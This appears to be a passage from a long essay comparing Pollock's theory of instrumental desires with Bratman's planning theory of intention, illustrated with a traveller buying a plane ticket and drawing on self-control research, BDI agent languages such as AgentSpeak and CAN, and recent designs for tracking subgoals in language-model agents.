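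If her friend phones to say there is only an even chance she'll be free, the value of the tail falls to 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20, and Ruth should go sailing even though she has a ticket. But if nothing goes wrong, the tail usually becomes more valuable as the agent pays the costs of the plan. A reasonable agent is therefore often harder to distract near the end of a plan than at the beginning, and an onlooker may wrongly suspect it of the sunk cost fallacy.

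The rule works less well when two actions conflict only for the moment. At noon Ruth could buy her ticket or join some colleagues for lunch, which would be worth 5 to her. Since 30 is more than 5, the rule has her buy the ticket and miss lunch, though she could easily buy it at one o'clock. What matters is how much she would lose by waiting. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the flight will sell out during lunch, and she would then drive (worth 15), waiting costs her 0.1 × (30 − 15) = 1.5, and she should have lunch first. If the chance were one in two, waiting would cost 7.5 and she should buy the ticket first. A better rule would be

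strength = value of the tail if she acts now − value of the tail if she does the other thing first

This gives the same result as Pollock's rule in the sailing case, because saying yes to her colleague would end her own plan and leave a tail worth nothing. Pollock's later view, that an agent should evaluate changes to its whole set of plans, also gives the right answer about lunch, because Ruth would compare "lunch, then the ticket" with "the ticket and no lunch".

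### The starving sailor

The tail rule applies only to desires that come from plans. Pollock seems to assume that the strength of desires from optative dispositions will also match the value of satisfying them, since he thinks a rational agent should always do what it most wants. Hitchcock finds this assumption implausible. Someone who must ration a limited supply of food or drink to survive may fiercely want to consume it now and only weakly want to wait.

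Suppose a shipwrecked sailor has enough biscuits for one good meal or for six days of small portions. Eating them all now is worth 10 to him, and rationing them is worth 70, because a ship may come. But he is starving, so his desire to eat has a strength of 90 and his desire to wait only 30. If he acts on the stronger desire, he will eat everything, even though he knows that rationing is much better.

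If the sailor were fully rational in Pollock's sense, he would lose his desire to eat the biscuits on judging that desire to be bad. Losing his hunger as well would be bad design, because hunger should keep him looking out for fish. But Pollock can separate the sailor's desire for relief from hunger, which should last, from his desire to eat *these biscuits now*, which he could lose on seeing that eating them would ruin his chances. People often can't do this, however, and the theory should also account for a sailor who still longs for the biscuits but leaves them alone.

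Hitchcock suggests that the agent could also rationally override the desire, leaving it as strong as ever but not acting on it. This fits the rest of Pollock's theory, in which reasoning can override Q&I modules, but it requires changing the strongest-desire rule. The agent would act on the strongest desire *that reasoning has not blocked*, much as OSCAR accepts a conclusion only if nothing defeats the argument for it.

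One could instead keep the rule and say that "strongest" doesn't mean "most fiercely felt". If the sailor rations his biscuits, then his desire to wait moved him more, however faint it felt. But this risks making the rule trivial, because whatever an agent does will count as what it most wanted. To avoid that, we need some way to tell how strong a desire is before the agent acts. Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that a person's own judgement about what they want most can help determine which desire is strongest, in the sense that matters when people ask themselves "What do I want to do?" If so, when the sailor concludes that he wants to live more than he wants to eat, he may be changing the balance between those desires as well as reporting it. That helps in close cases, but it probably wouldn't help much with a gap like the one between 90 and 30.

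### Whether anyone can resist their strongest desire

Philosophers have debated a general form of the sailor's problem. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* presents it as three claims that can't all be true:

1. If an agent most strongly desires to do something and believes she is free to do it, she will try to do it, if she does anything intentionally at all.
2. During some period, she most strongly desires to do it and is free to do it.
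3. During that period, she intentionally doesn't do it.

The psychologically minded replies all try to make room for self-control by revising the first claim, but they differ over how active the agent is. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith imagine Frog and Toad, who care more about health than pleasure, in front of some cookies. At that moment, their desire to eat the cookies is stronger than their desire not to. Then it strikes them that the cookies are unappealing lumps of fat. The thought connects their desire for health with leaving the cookies alone, and they don't eat them. They didn't decide to have this thought; they are disposed to have such thoughts at such times. Chandra Sripada objects that willpower feels like something people *do*. A sailor who can only hope that the biscuits will suddenly disgust him has little control over himself.

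Alfred Mele gives the agent a more active role. In his example, Ian wants to keep watching television more than he wants to get back to work, but he tells himself, "Get off your butt, Ian, and paint that shed!" Mele argues that Ian can give this order even while he wants to watch more than to work, because the desire to give it competes directly only with a desire *not* to give it, and Ian is paying little attention to any reasons for keeping quiet. He may be picturing his wife's surprise at the freshly painted shed. Once he has given the order, habit or a shift of attention can get him working. Sripada replies that this explains how a temptation passes but not how someone resists it while it lasts. His example is Mike, who is frightened of dogs but stays in his chair for several minutes while a Labrador sniffs his feet.

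Sripada's own solution divides the mind into a deliberative system and an emotional one, each of which can produce desires to act. In his example, Sally most wants to eat a slice of key lime pie. Her weaker judgement that she had better not starts a process that inhibits this desire, so she doesn't begin to reach for the pie. He adds that the force of this process doesn't belong to the judgement that started it, because otherwise one could say that the judgement had been the stronger motive all along.

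*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* accepts that the mind has several systems but faults Sripada for leaving out how the mind settles conflicts between them. Computational and neuroscientific models of choice suggest that once the systems have competed, people act on the strongest desire, barring accidents. People can control very strong desires, but not their strongest, and they do best when they use their understanding of how the competition works. For example, the sailor might hand the biscuits to a companion in the morning, when he is less hungry, with orders to give him one a day.

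This last view is close to Pollock's original rule, while overriding in Hitchcock's sense needs something like Sripada's inhibiting process. The disagreement is partly about what to count as part of a desire. If we count the force of the inhibiting process as part of Sally's desire to avoid the pie, she acts on her strongest desire, and if we don't, she resists it. Someone building an agent doesn't have to choose between these descriptions, but they do have to make sure that the agent's judgement about which action is better can affect what it does even while a fierce desire remains.

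### Plans that name their own cue

Ruth could also decide in advance what will prompt her to act: "When I finish lunch on Wednesday, I'll buy the ticket." Psychologists call a plan of this form an implementation intention. In 1993, Peter Gollwitzer contrasted such plans with goal intentions, which specify only what a person wants to do or achieve. Goal intentions often aren't enough to make people act. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which only about half of the people who wanted to be physically active did what they intended.

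In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals. Here d is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means that the average person with an if-then plan does better than about 74 per cent of the comparison group.

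The effect looks smaller now. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The average was 0.36 overall, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, and 0.27 for behaviour. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the analysis also corrected for this bias. One correction hardly changed the overall average (0.35), but another reduced it to 0.15, which would put the average planner ahead of only about 56 per cent of the comparison group. If-then plans probably help, but how much is uncertain.

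Results from field studies vary just as widely. The Behavioral Scientist describes one by Sheeran and Sheina Orbell, who asked some of the women at a rural English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Of these women, 92 per cent attended, compared with 69 per cent of the others. The study included only 114 women, and both groups were already keen to go. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 primary. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among those assigned to receive a call that prompted them to plan their vote, and 42.9 per cent among those assigned no call. Many people never answered the phone, which diluted the effect, and some of the difference may be due to the call itself rather than the planning.

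How these plans work matters more for Pollock's theory than how well they work. When Ruth finishes her lunch, she may feel a desire to buy the ticket, which competes with her other desires and wins. Or the end of lunch may set off the action without such a desire. The German psychologists Kurt Lewin and Narziss Ach had a similar dispute in the early twentieth century. Lewin thought that intentions work like needs, while Ach thought that they are only associations between a situation and a response.

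Much of the evidence favours Ach. Bieleke and colleagues report that people with if-then plans respond quickly and with little effort, sometimes without consciously intending to, and find it harder to hold the response back. In one experiment, students sorted shapes by pressing keys, and some had made an if-then plan for one shape. Those with the plan were about a tenth of a second faster with that shape than students who had only a goal, but they made more mistakes with similar shapes that needed a different key (9.5 per cent against 5.7).

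In another experiment, E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister asked students to find out what year the actor Bill Murray was born while they worked through a series of websites. Some planned to look it up when they reached the film database IMDb. These students did better than the others if they reached IMDb, but worse if they reached only Wikipedia, which would have worked just as well. They seem to have been waiting for IMDb as their cue, whereas someone moved by a desire for the answer should take it wherever it turns up, like the traveller who saw a drugstore and remembered his toothpaste.

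Yet the goal still matters. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects among people who were highly motivated, which an association alone wouldn't lead one to expect. (They also found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans, which is just what one would expect of an association.) Legrand and colleagues tested what happens when following the plan has a cost. Bieleke and colleagues describe how students tried to pick a matching card as fast as possible, when the card that appeared first brought unpleasant consequences. The figures show how often they chose that card:

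| Consequence | Students' intention | First quarter of the task | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst of noise | Goal only | 74% | 60% |
| A burst of noise | If-then plan | 72% | 70% |
| Loss of money | Goal only | 60% | 39% |
| Loss of money | If-then plan | 72% | 31% |

The noise deterred the students who had only a goal, but it made little difference to those with a plan. Losing money deterred both groups. If the cue produced a desire as strong as the tail was worth, the noise should have weakened that desire at least a little. It seems more likely that the cue triggers the action directly, as long as the person still thinks the goal is worth the drawbacks.

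In Pollock's terms, an if-then plan resembles a Q&I module that the agent has made for itself more than it resembles an ordinary partial plan. Gollwitzer and Oettingen write that such plans "delegate control" over starting an action to a situational cue. Ruth weighs her options when she makes the plan, so she may need no present-tense action desire at the end of lunch on Wednesday. She would still need one if she had planned only to buy the ticket some time this week, because no particular cue would prompt her and she would have to choose when to fit it in among the other things she wants to do.

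Delegating to a quick module has the usual drawback that the module is inflexible. The students who lost money had many trials to change their behaviour, but they still chose the costly card about a third of the time in the last quarter of the task. If Ruth's friend cancels on Wednesday morning, Ruth has to stop herself on the first try, before she presses the button.

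## How programmed agents carry out the same functions

Ruth's desire for a ticket makes her return to an unfinished plan and work out how to get the ticket. A machine that carries out plans also needs something that makes it resume unfinished plans and work out the missing steps, but this doesn't have to be a desire. Even OSCAR, which Pollock designed to fit his own theory, does much of this without desires.

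### OSCAR's chain of queries

In OSCAR, the practical part of the program mostly asks questions, which Pollock calls queries, and the part that reasons about facts tries to answer them. According to *The Theoretical Basis*, the second chapter of the program's manual, OSCAR stores each query with instructions for what to do with the answer. Often the instruction is to ask something else. For an agent in Ruth's position, the chain would look like this:

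| Query | Answer | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| Which goals are suitable? | Seeing her friend | Asks which plans for this goal it should adopt |
| Which plan for seeing her friend should it adopt? | Flying | Asks whether the conditions for the plan's steps hold |
| Does she have the money for a ticket? | Yes | Starts the purchase |

The first query is permanent, and OSCAR adds the others as it goes along.

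OSCAR can treat the second query like a question of fact because it "doxastifies" plan adoption, meaning it represents adopting a plan as a belief. Pollock describes this as a technical trick. With it, he can use the defeasible reasoner that the agent needs anyway for its beliefs, instead of building a second one for its plans.

Doxastification also applies to starting an action. If OSCAR believes that it should adopt a plan and that the conditions for one of the steps hold, it has a reason to believe that the step is "executable". It sends executable actions to the ACTION-INITIATOR module, which starts them. In the 1995 account, Ruth presses "buy" because that is what she most wants to do at that moment. In the manual, a belief replaces her present-tense action desire, and the chapter describes no competition between desires at this stage.

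### Whether a query is a desire under another name

The manual's diagram of the program has desires in two places. Some come from optative dispositions and propose goals, and others are desires to find something out. None come from adopting a plan. Where the 1995 account would put Ruth's desire for a ticket, the diagram contains an interest in whether the conditions for the plan's steps hold.

This interest is a lot like an instrumental desire, since it comes from adopting a plan, concerns something the plan requires, and leads to more reasoning. But "no" answers the question "Does Ruth have a ticket?" as well as "yes" does, while learning that she has no ticket wouldn't satisfy a desire for one. To work like the desire, the interest needs an instruction for what to do with the answer. The chapter gives one only for "yes", which is to start the action. If Ruth had decided to fly without planning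 how to get a ticket, OSCAR would also need an instruction for "no", such as "look for a plan for getting one".

With that addition, the query and its instructions would do nearly everything that an instrumental desire does in Pollock's theory. Without it, the program could find that Ruth has no ticket and do nothing about it. The addition matters less if OSCAR works out the steps before it adopts the plan, since a plan that already includes buying a ticket only requires the program to check that she has the money. So OSCAR needs something like an instrumental desire mainly when its plans are partial.

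An instrumental desire should also lapse when its plan does, so the program needs a record of what each question is for. Pollock's undated paper *OSCAR* includes the program's record of a small problem, in which an agent in a library has to find out the time. OSCAR starts with the question of how to know the time, derives from it the question of how to be at the clock, and derives from that the question of how to be in the library. The record shows which question each derived question serves. These questions arise while OSCAR is still looking for a plan, so they correspond to the ticket Ruth was only considering. But if the program kept the same kind of record after adopting a plan, it could drop its questions about tickets once it no longer planned to fly.

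Pollock also wants an agent to be able to reorder its list of things to think about, like a student who does the easy exam questions first. Ruth could then move the ticket ahead of her tax return. But he sees a danger that the agent will use this ability to avoid a problem, as a scientist can when a cherished theory is in trouble. Ruth could likewise keep putting off the ticket because she suspects she can't afford it.

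### How much of OSCAR Pollock built

Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, a different, shorter paper, calls the program "a fully implemented architecture for a cognitive agent". The manual specifies that the general reasoner and its connections to practical reasoning and action worked, but the practical reasoning itself was "not yet fully implemented". In a third *OSCAR* paper, Pollock says the architecture had existed since the early 1990s but was only "the skeleton of an agent". Among other things, it still needed rules for reasoning about how to carry out a plan, the stage at which instrumental desires would operate.

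OSCAR's reasoner was on average 40 times faster than Otter, one of the most successful theorem provers of the time, on a set of 212 problems. The planner was "not particularly impressive" by Pollock's own account, and roughly equal to a program that other researchers had published in 1992. OSCAR is therefore good evidence that a program can find plans by reasoning defeasibly about them, but hardly any evidence that instrumental desires make an agent work better, because Pollock never finished the part of the program that would have tested this.

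### A ticket in AgentSpeak

Other researchers did build programs that adopt partial plans and carry them out. Many belong to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) family, which draws on Bratman's theory of intention. Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak, an influential BDI programming language, in 1996, and Jason is a well-known implementation of it.

*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) gives the general form of an AgentSpeak plan: a goal, then the conditions under which the agent may adopt the plan, then the steps. A program for Ruth's trip might contain these three plans, written for Jason:

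```
+!see_friend : friend_is_free
    <- !have_ticket; go_to_ohare; board_flight; take_taxi.

+!have_ticket : website_works
    <- buy_online.

-!have_ticket : knows_airline_number
    <- buy_by_phone.
```

An exclamation mark indicates a goal, and steps without one are actions that the program can simply perform. The minus sign means that the third plan is for when an attempt to get a ticket has failed.

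Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, describe how such programs run. Here the process would go as follows:

1. The program receives the goal of seeing the friend, which counts as an event. It looks for a plan that matches the event, finds the first one, checks that the friend is free, and starts a new intention with this plan in it.
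2. The first step is a subgoal, so the program can't simply perform it. It posts another event, which names the subgoal and the intention it belongs to.
3. The program finds the plan for having a ticket, checks that the website works, and puts this plan on top of the first one. An intention in these programs is a stack of plans, and the program always works on the top plan.
4. It buys the ticket. The top plan is now finished, so the program removes it and carries on with the plan underneath, which says to go to O'Hare.

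This is close to the 1995 account. The program commits to the first plan even though that plan leaves open how to get a ticket, and the subgoal then starts a search for a way to get one. But AgentSpeak splits the desire's functions between the event, which starts the search and then disappears, and the stack, which keeps the program's place in the plan.

AgentSpeak also takes up the steps of a plan in turn. Pollock's descriptions of OSCAR leave open whether it does the same. If getting a taxi were a subgoal too, the AgentSpeak program would do nothing about it until it had landed in Los Angeles. This saves effort, but the program might land with no way of getting one. A later language, CAN-PLAN, lets the programmer have the program find a complete way of carrying out a plan before it takes the first step.

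The program does very little planning compared with Pollock's agent. It picks from plans a programmer has written, and the basic language does not compare their value. The programmer could add the condition that the fare must be below 35, the point at which driving became the better choice in the earlier figures. But this limit would be wrong once Ruth planned to drive to her sister's wedding in Denver, because then, even with a free ticket, flying would only be as good as driving on from there.

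### When the program cannot get the ticket

Suppose the airline's website rejects the payment. Khan (2007) points out in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* that the original AgentSpeak could not handle failed plans. But Jason posts an event for the failed subgoal and looks for a plan that matches it. In this case, it finds the third plan and phones the airline. If that works, the program goes on to O'Hare.

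If the program lacks the airline's number, no plan matches, and Jason drops the whole intention. The program then stops trying to reach the friend because it couldn't buy a plane ticket, even if a car is available. To prevent this, the programmer has to anticipate the problem and write a plan for driving. Ruth doesn't depend on such foresight because, on Pollock's account, her desire to see her friend survives the failure and can start a new search.

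CAN, the language that CAN-PLAN extends, comes closer to this. When a CAN agent chooses a plan for a goal, it keeps the other suitable plans and tries one of them if the first fails.

### Descriptions and procedures

In the AgentSpeak example, `have_ticket` is only a name that the program uses to find a plan. It doesn't specify what having a ticket consists of. Researchers call this a procedural goal, because it amounts to a procedure call. A declarative goal describes the agent's target state, so the program can check whether the agent has reached it.

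Khan illustrates the difference with a hungry cat. The cat knows there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and then onto the table. When it is on the chair, someone moves the chair out of range. If the cat has a procedural goal, only to carry out these two jumps, the goal fails along with the plan, but if its goal is to be next to the food, it can look for another way up. If the cat instead found food on the chair, with the procedural goal it would still jump to the table.

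The same thing can happen with Ruth's ticket:

| What happens | Procedural goal | Declarative goal |
|---|---|---|
| Her friend sends her a ticket before she buys one | The program buys a second ticket | The program drops the subgoal |
| The website takes her money but issues no ticket | The program goes to O'Hare without one | The program tries again |

A programmer can handle such cases one at a time. But the ticket might arrive at any point, so in some languages the programmer needs a separate rule for each stage of the plan. Khan counts three rules for a plan of just three actions.

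CAN instead attaches two conditions to a goal:

Goal(success condition, plans, failure condition)

For the ticket, the goal might be "Ruth has a ticket", the plans "buy online" and "buy by phone", and the failure condition "the flight is sold out". The program stops trying only when Ruth has a ticket or the flight is sold out. If it finishes a plan and Ruth still has no ticket, it tries another, and if it runs out of plans, it starts again from the first.

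### Dropping a subgoal that has become pointless

These conditions aren't enough if Ruth's friend cancels. Ruth still has no ticket and the flight still has seats, so the program would keep trying to buy one. To stop, it needs a record that the ticket was only for the visit. Khan found in 2007 that most agent languages didn't record this kind of dependence, so an agent could drop a goal and keep working on its subgoals. One language, an extension of 3APL, did store each plan with the goal it was for, but didn't specify how to use that information.

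A program can record the dependence in a stack. In a design that Bordini and colleagues first presented in 2020, each plan includes a condition that is true once the goal has been achieved. The program checks these conditions from the bottom of the stack upward. If Ruth's friend turns up on her doorstep in Chicago, the program removes the goal of seeing her and everything above it, including the half-finished purchase.

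That check removes only goals that the agent has achieved, so it wouldn't remove the goal of a cancelled visit. But a programmer using this design can also put rules for reacting to events inside a plan, so the plan for the visit could include a rule for handling a message from the friend. These rules apply only while the program is pursuing the goal. In one test, Bordini and colleagues had an agent invite eleven others to bid for a task. An ordinary Jason agent wasted time on bids that arrived before it had finished sending the invitations. The new version, which ignored bids until it was ready for them, was faster.

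Stacks also handle part of the case in which Ruth has both a visit and a job interview in Los Angeles. Each intention has its own subgoal of having a ticket, so if the friend cancels, the program keeps looking for one for the interview. If neither is cancelled, the achievement condition stops the program from buying two, because the first purchase satisfies both subgoals. But the program wouldn't check whether the interview alone is worth the fare. And if a cheaper train became available, no condition about tickets or friends would make it switch. For that, it would have to compare plans by their value, as Pollock's agent does.

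### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model doesn't need a library of plans, because the model can generate a new subgoal in words whenever the agent needs one. The agent still has to keep the subgoals that matter and drop the rest, and recent designs for this resemble the older ones.

*Use and Disuse* (2026), for example, gives its agent a stack of purposes, with the broad aim at the bottom. Each entry must have a label, a reason and a condition for ending it, which covers both success and failure. A setback counts as neither, so if the airline's website crashed, the agent would keep the purpose of getting a ticket and add the purpose of finding another way to pay. Each entry is much like CAN's construct written in plain English, with a reason added.

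The purposes on this stack never run in parallel, so the stack can't hold an unrelated task that the agent must do next week. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) handles such tasks with a list of pending intentions. Each intention has an objective and, if needed, a condition that should activate it, but it doesn't have to specify an action. It stays on the list until the agent resolves it, even if nobody mentions it again, and the program avoids deleting the observations connected with it. The traveller who forgot his toothpaste could have used an entry with toothpaste as the objective and passing a shop as the condition.

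The planner in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) sets one short-term objective at a time instead of using a stack. It keeps the objective unless something the objective depends on turns out to be false. Each new objective replaces the last, so old subgoals can't remain, but the planner has to work out what comes next from the overall task.

All these agents need to recognise when they have achieved a subgoal. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a web agent that ticks subgoals off a checklist by checking the log of its actions. In one example, the user asks the agent to check their to-do list, and it marks the subgoal of reviewing the items as done because it listed them in its reasoning. An AgentSpeak program would compare a condition with its stored beliefs, whereas here the language model judges whether the agent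 has done enough. This allows for vaguer subgoals, but the agent may drop one before achieving it.

Recognising that a subgoal is hopeless is harder. In *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026), the agent checks whether its current goal is still relevant and feasible, separately from deciding how to divide up the task after a failure. If Ruth's friend cancels, buying the ticket is no longer relevant, and if the flight sells out, it is no longer feasible. If the website crashes, buying the ticket is still both, and the agent only needs another way to do it.

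Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested whether language models notice when a task is impossible. They made solvable tasks impossible, for example by taking away the only truck in the city where a package had to go. The models recognised the problem in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old and don't reason at length before answering, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. They do show that an agent can be fairly good at planning and still be bad at giving up. GPT-4o solved up to 78 per cent of the solvable tasks but recognised at most four of the ten impossible ones under any method.

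A user may also change the goal partway through a conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) points out that by then the old goal may already have led to conclusions, plans and choices. Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help. Two systems that compressed the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, against 0.367 for a model that simply continued the conversation.

Suppose Ruth has asked such an agent to arrange her flight, and it has already written to her manager to ask for Friday afternoon off. If she then cancels the trip, the agent should stop looking for a ticket and withdraw the request. It can do this only if it has recorded that it made the request because of the flight. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a program that stores the name of its current task doesn't have a commitment in the BDI sense unless it also records why the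 task is still active and what would end it.

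## Whether intentions already do this work

Pollock took the idea of intentions from the American philosopher Michael Bratman and added desires between the intention and the next step. On Bratman's theory, these desires look unnecessary. Ruth's decision to fly already commits her to getting a ticket in time, whether or not she comes to want one.

### Bratman's theory of intention

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that an intention is not just a combination of desires and beliefs. He says people are "planning creatures" who sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Suppose two airlines fly to Los Angeles at four o'clock from different terminals, and Ruth has no reason to prefer either. Once she picks one, she knows which terminal to go to, even though she still likes both flights equally.

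In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory that treats intentions as parts of larger, usually incomplete plans. He calls intentions "conduct-controlling" and a desire only a "potential influencer" of action. Ruth may spend years wanting to learn the cello without ever trying. But if she intends to fly on Friday, and when Friday comes she still intends to and is able to, she will fly or at least try to.

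Intentions must also meet standards that don't apply to desires. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, names consistency, means-end coherence and stability.

Consistency means that an agent could carry out all its plans together in a world where its beliefs are true. In Bratman's example, he can reasonably want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both, but he can't reasonably *intend* both. Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in its plan in time, with as much detail as it thinks it needs to succeed. If Ruth still intends to fly on Friday morning and has done nothing about a ticket, she has made a mistake in her practical reasoning that she wouldn't have made if she had only wanted to fly. Stability means that she doesn't keep reopening the question of whether to go.

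This theory explains much of what Pollock wanted instrumental desires to explain. Ruth's plan lacks a way to get a ticket, and she has to find one because she intends to fly. If she gives up that intention, she no longer has to find a way to get a ticket.

Bratman first defended these standards by appealing to people's limited time and attention. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, explains why Bratman came to think this wasn't enough. A policy of not reconsidering may be best overall, but if Ruth knows that reconsidering today would lead to a better choice, sticking to the policy looks like "plan-worship". Bratman later answered that planning is part of how people govern their own lives, which they care about at every moment. Millgram doubts that people care so much about self-governance, since many take jobs that leave them subject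 to their employers' whims. He adds that an officer who plans badly while following orders seems to make the same mistake as someone who plans badly for himself.

Pollock avoids plan-worship by making the value of the rest of the plan the reason for the next step. When Ruth knows a different plan would be better, she has no leftover reason to stick to the old one.

### A design that ignores most options

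Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. (Martha Pollack, one of its designers, is not John Pollock.) Here is how it would handle Ruth's ticket:

1. The *means-end reasoner* takes each incomplete plan and proposes ways to complete it. It may do this at any time, but it must do so once the plan is in danger of becoming incoherent. For Ruth, it proposes several flights.
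2. The *opportunity analyser* proposes options that have nothing to do with her existing plans, such as a colleague's invitation to go sailing.
3. The *compatibility filter* removes options that conflict with plans she has already adopted. If she has a meeting on Friday at one, it removes the flight that leaves at one. It also removes the sailing trip.
4. The *filter override* looks out for problems and opportunities important enough to justify reopening a plan. It can put a removed option back.
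5. *Deliberation* weighs the options that remain, using her beliefs and desires, and adds the winner to her plans as a new intention.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less effort than deliberation. It could, for example, check only whether two activities overlap in time or place. Such a rough check will sometimes let through an option that conflicts, or block one that doesn't.

The override has to be rough too. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along.

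| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Whether it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the thinking costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, because the thinking changes nothing |
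| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better, and easy to compare | Carries on | No, because a quick comparison would have been worthwhile |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, because the comparison would have held up more important work |

No design could get all six cases right. To know whether reconsidering would help, Rosie would have to already know the result, and then there would be no need to reconsider. Making the robot less likely to waste time reconsidering also makes it more likely to miss a real improvement.

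Bratman and colleagues left open what should trigger the override. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, proposes that an agent should reconsider when it can tell, with almost no effort, that a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect. Ruth can see at a glance that the train fare is 10 and the air fare is 20. If that difference is large enough, she should reconsider flying. Using the earlier figures, she would then find that the train is better by 15.

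### Pollock's model beside Bratman's

Pollock himself says in *Planning Agents* that OSCAR has the same general structure as this design. The main differences concern what happens between adopting a plan and carrying out a step:

| | Bratman and colleagues | Pollock |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the agent return to an unfinished plan | The need to keep the plan coherent | An instrumental desire |
| What starts a step | An intention to act now | A present-tense action desire |
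| What happens to a tempting option that conflicts with the plan | The agent ignores it unless it triggers the override | The agent takes it if the desire for it is stronger |
| The basic measure of value | Desires | Situation-liking |

Hitchcock argues that Pollock's model is better than Bratman's, but most of his reasons have little to do with instrumental desires. He praises Pollock's model for letting an agent criticise its own desires and for including Q&I modules. Bratman's design could adopt both features without adding a desire for each step of a plan.

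Hitchcock's reason for positing present-tense action desires is that a plan may leave the timing of its steps open. For instrumental desires, he says only where they come from, what they do, and that they can be criticised by criticising the plan. An intention to get a ticket has the same origin and role, and can be criticised in the same way. His comparison therefore supports Pollock's likings much more than Pollock's instrumental desires.

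One of Hitchcock's criticisms of Pollock favours Bratman. Hitchcock objects that Pollock's agent can't belong to a group that makes decisions together, whereas Bratman thinks plans help people coordinate with one another as well as with their own future actions. Ruth's friend can book a restaurant for Friday because Ruth has decided to come. Booking would be less wise if Ruth might cancel as soon as she wanted something else slightly more.

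### A planned step against an appetite

Suppose Ruth hasn't bought her ticket when the sailing invitation arrives. On the earlier figures, the rest of her plan is worth 30 and her desire to go sailing has strength 40. Pollock's agent acts on the stronger desire, so it goes sailing. Bratman's agent considers the invitation only if it triggers the override. Suppose also that sailing really is worth 40. If thinking the matter over would use up 3 of that value, Bratman's agent loses 7 by ignoring the invitation. If it would use up 12, Bratman's agent saves 2.

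Pollock's agent seems to do better here, because it can compare the two desires without deliberating. But the comparison works only if the strengths are right, and the shipwrecked sailor's hunger has a strength of 90 when eating all his biscuits is worth only 10. Bratman's design avoids this mistake if the sailor has adopted a plan to ration the biscuits. Eating them all conflicts with the plan, so the filter removes that option before his hunger can influence the decision.

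But some sailors with such a plan would eat the biscuits, and the 1988 design doesn't account for this. In that design, desires affect action only through deliberation, so hunger can't override a plan that the agent isn't reconsidering. Bratman could rightly say that a sailor who gives in has failed to do what he rationally ought to do, but that doesn't predict when sailors will give in. Pollock's model does, because a planned step and an appetite each produce a desire to act now, and the agent acts on the stronger one.

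This is an advantage in describing human beings, but it comes from present-tense action desires. The sailor already has the biscuits and knows how many he may eat today, so he has no planning left to do, and an instrumental desire would make no difference to him.

### How much, and when

Intentions don't seem to come in degrees. Ruth has either decided to fly or she hasn't. But how far she will go to get a ticket does come in degrees, since she should pay up to 15 above the normal fare. The strength of an instrumental desire could set this limit.

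On Bratman's account, the limit can come from deliberation instead. When the means-end reasoner proposes a ticket at 40, Ruth can consider how much she wants to see her friend and what driving would cost her, and reject the ticket. But she has to repeat this reasoning for every expensive ticket unless she stores the result.

Timing is harder for both views. Bratman distinguishes an intention to start his car later today from an intention to start it now. The second does the same job as Pollock's desire to act now. But Ruth intends to buy her ticket "some time this week", and something has to turn that into an intention to buy it now. On the 1988 design, she must start looking for a ticket when her plan is in danger of becoming incoherent. Bratman and colleagues say they haven't solved the problem of detecting such dangers. A desire that grows stronger as seats sell out would be one solution,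 but Pollock's rule for the strength of desires doesn't provide it.

Some steps never become urgent at any particular moment. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, imagines baking a cake while listening to the radio. Listening for another millisecond will never ruin the cake, and he always prefers to listen a little longer, but if he always does what he prefers, he'll never bake it. A stronger desire for the cake wouldn't help, because one more millisecond still wouldn't ruin it. Tenenbaum answers that at each moment he *may* go back to the cake although he would rather listen, and that he must do so at some point, though not at any particular moment.

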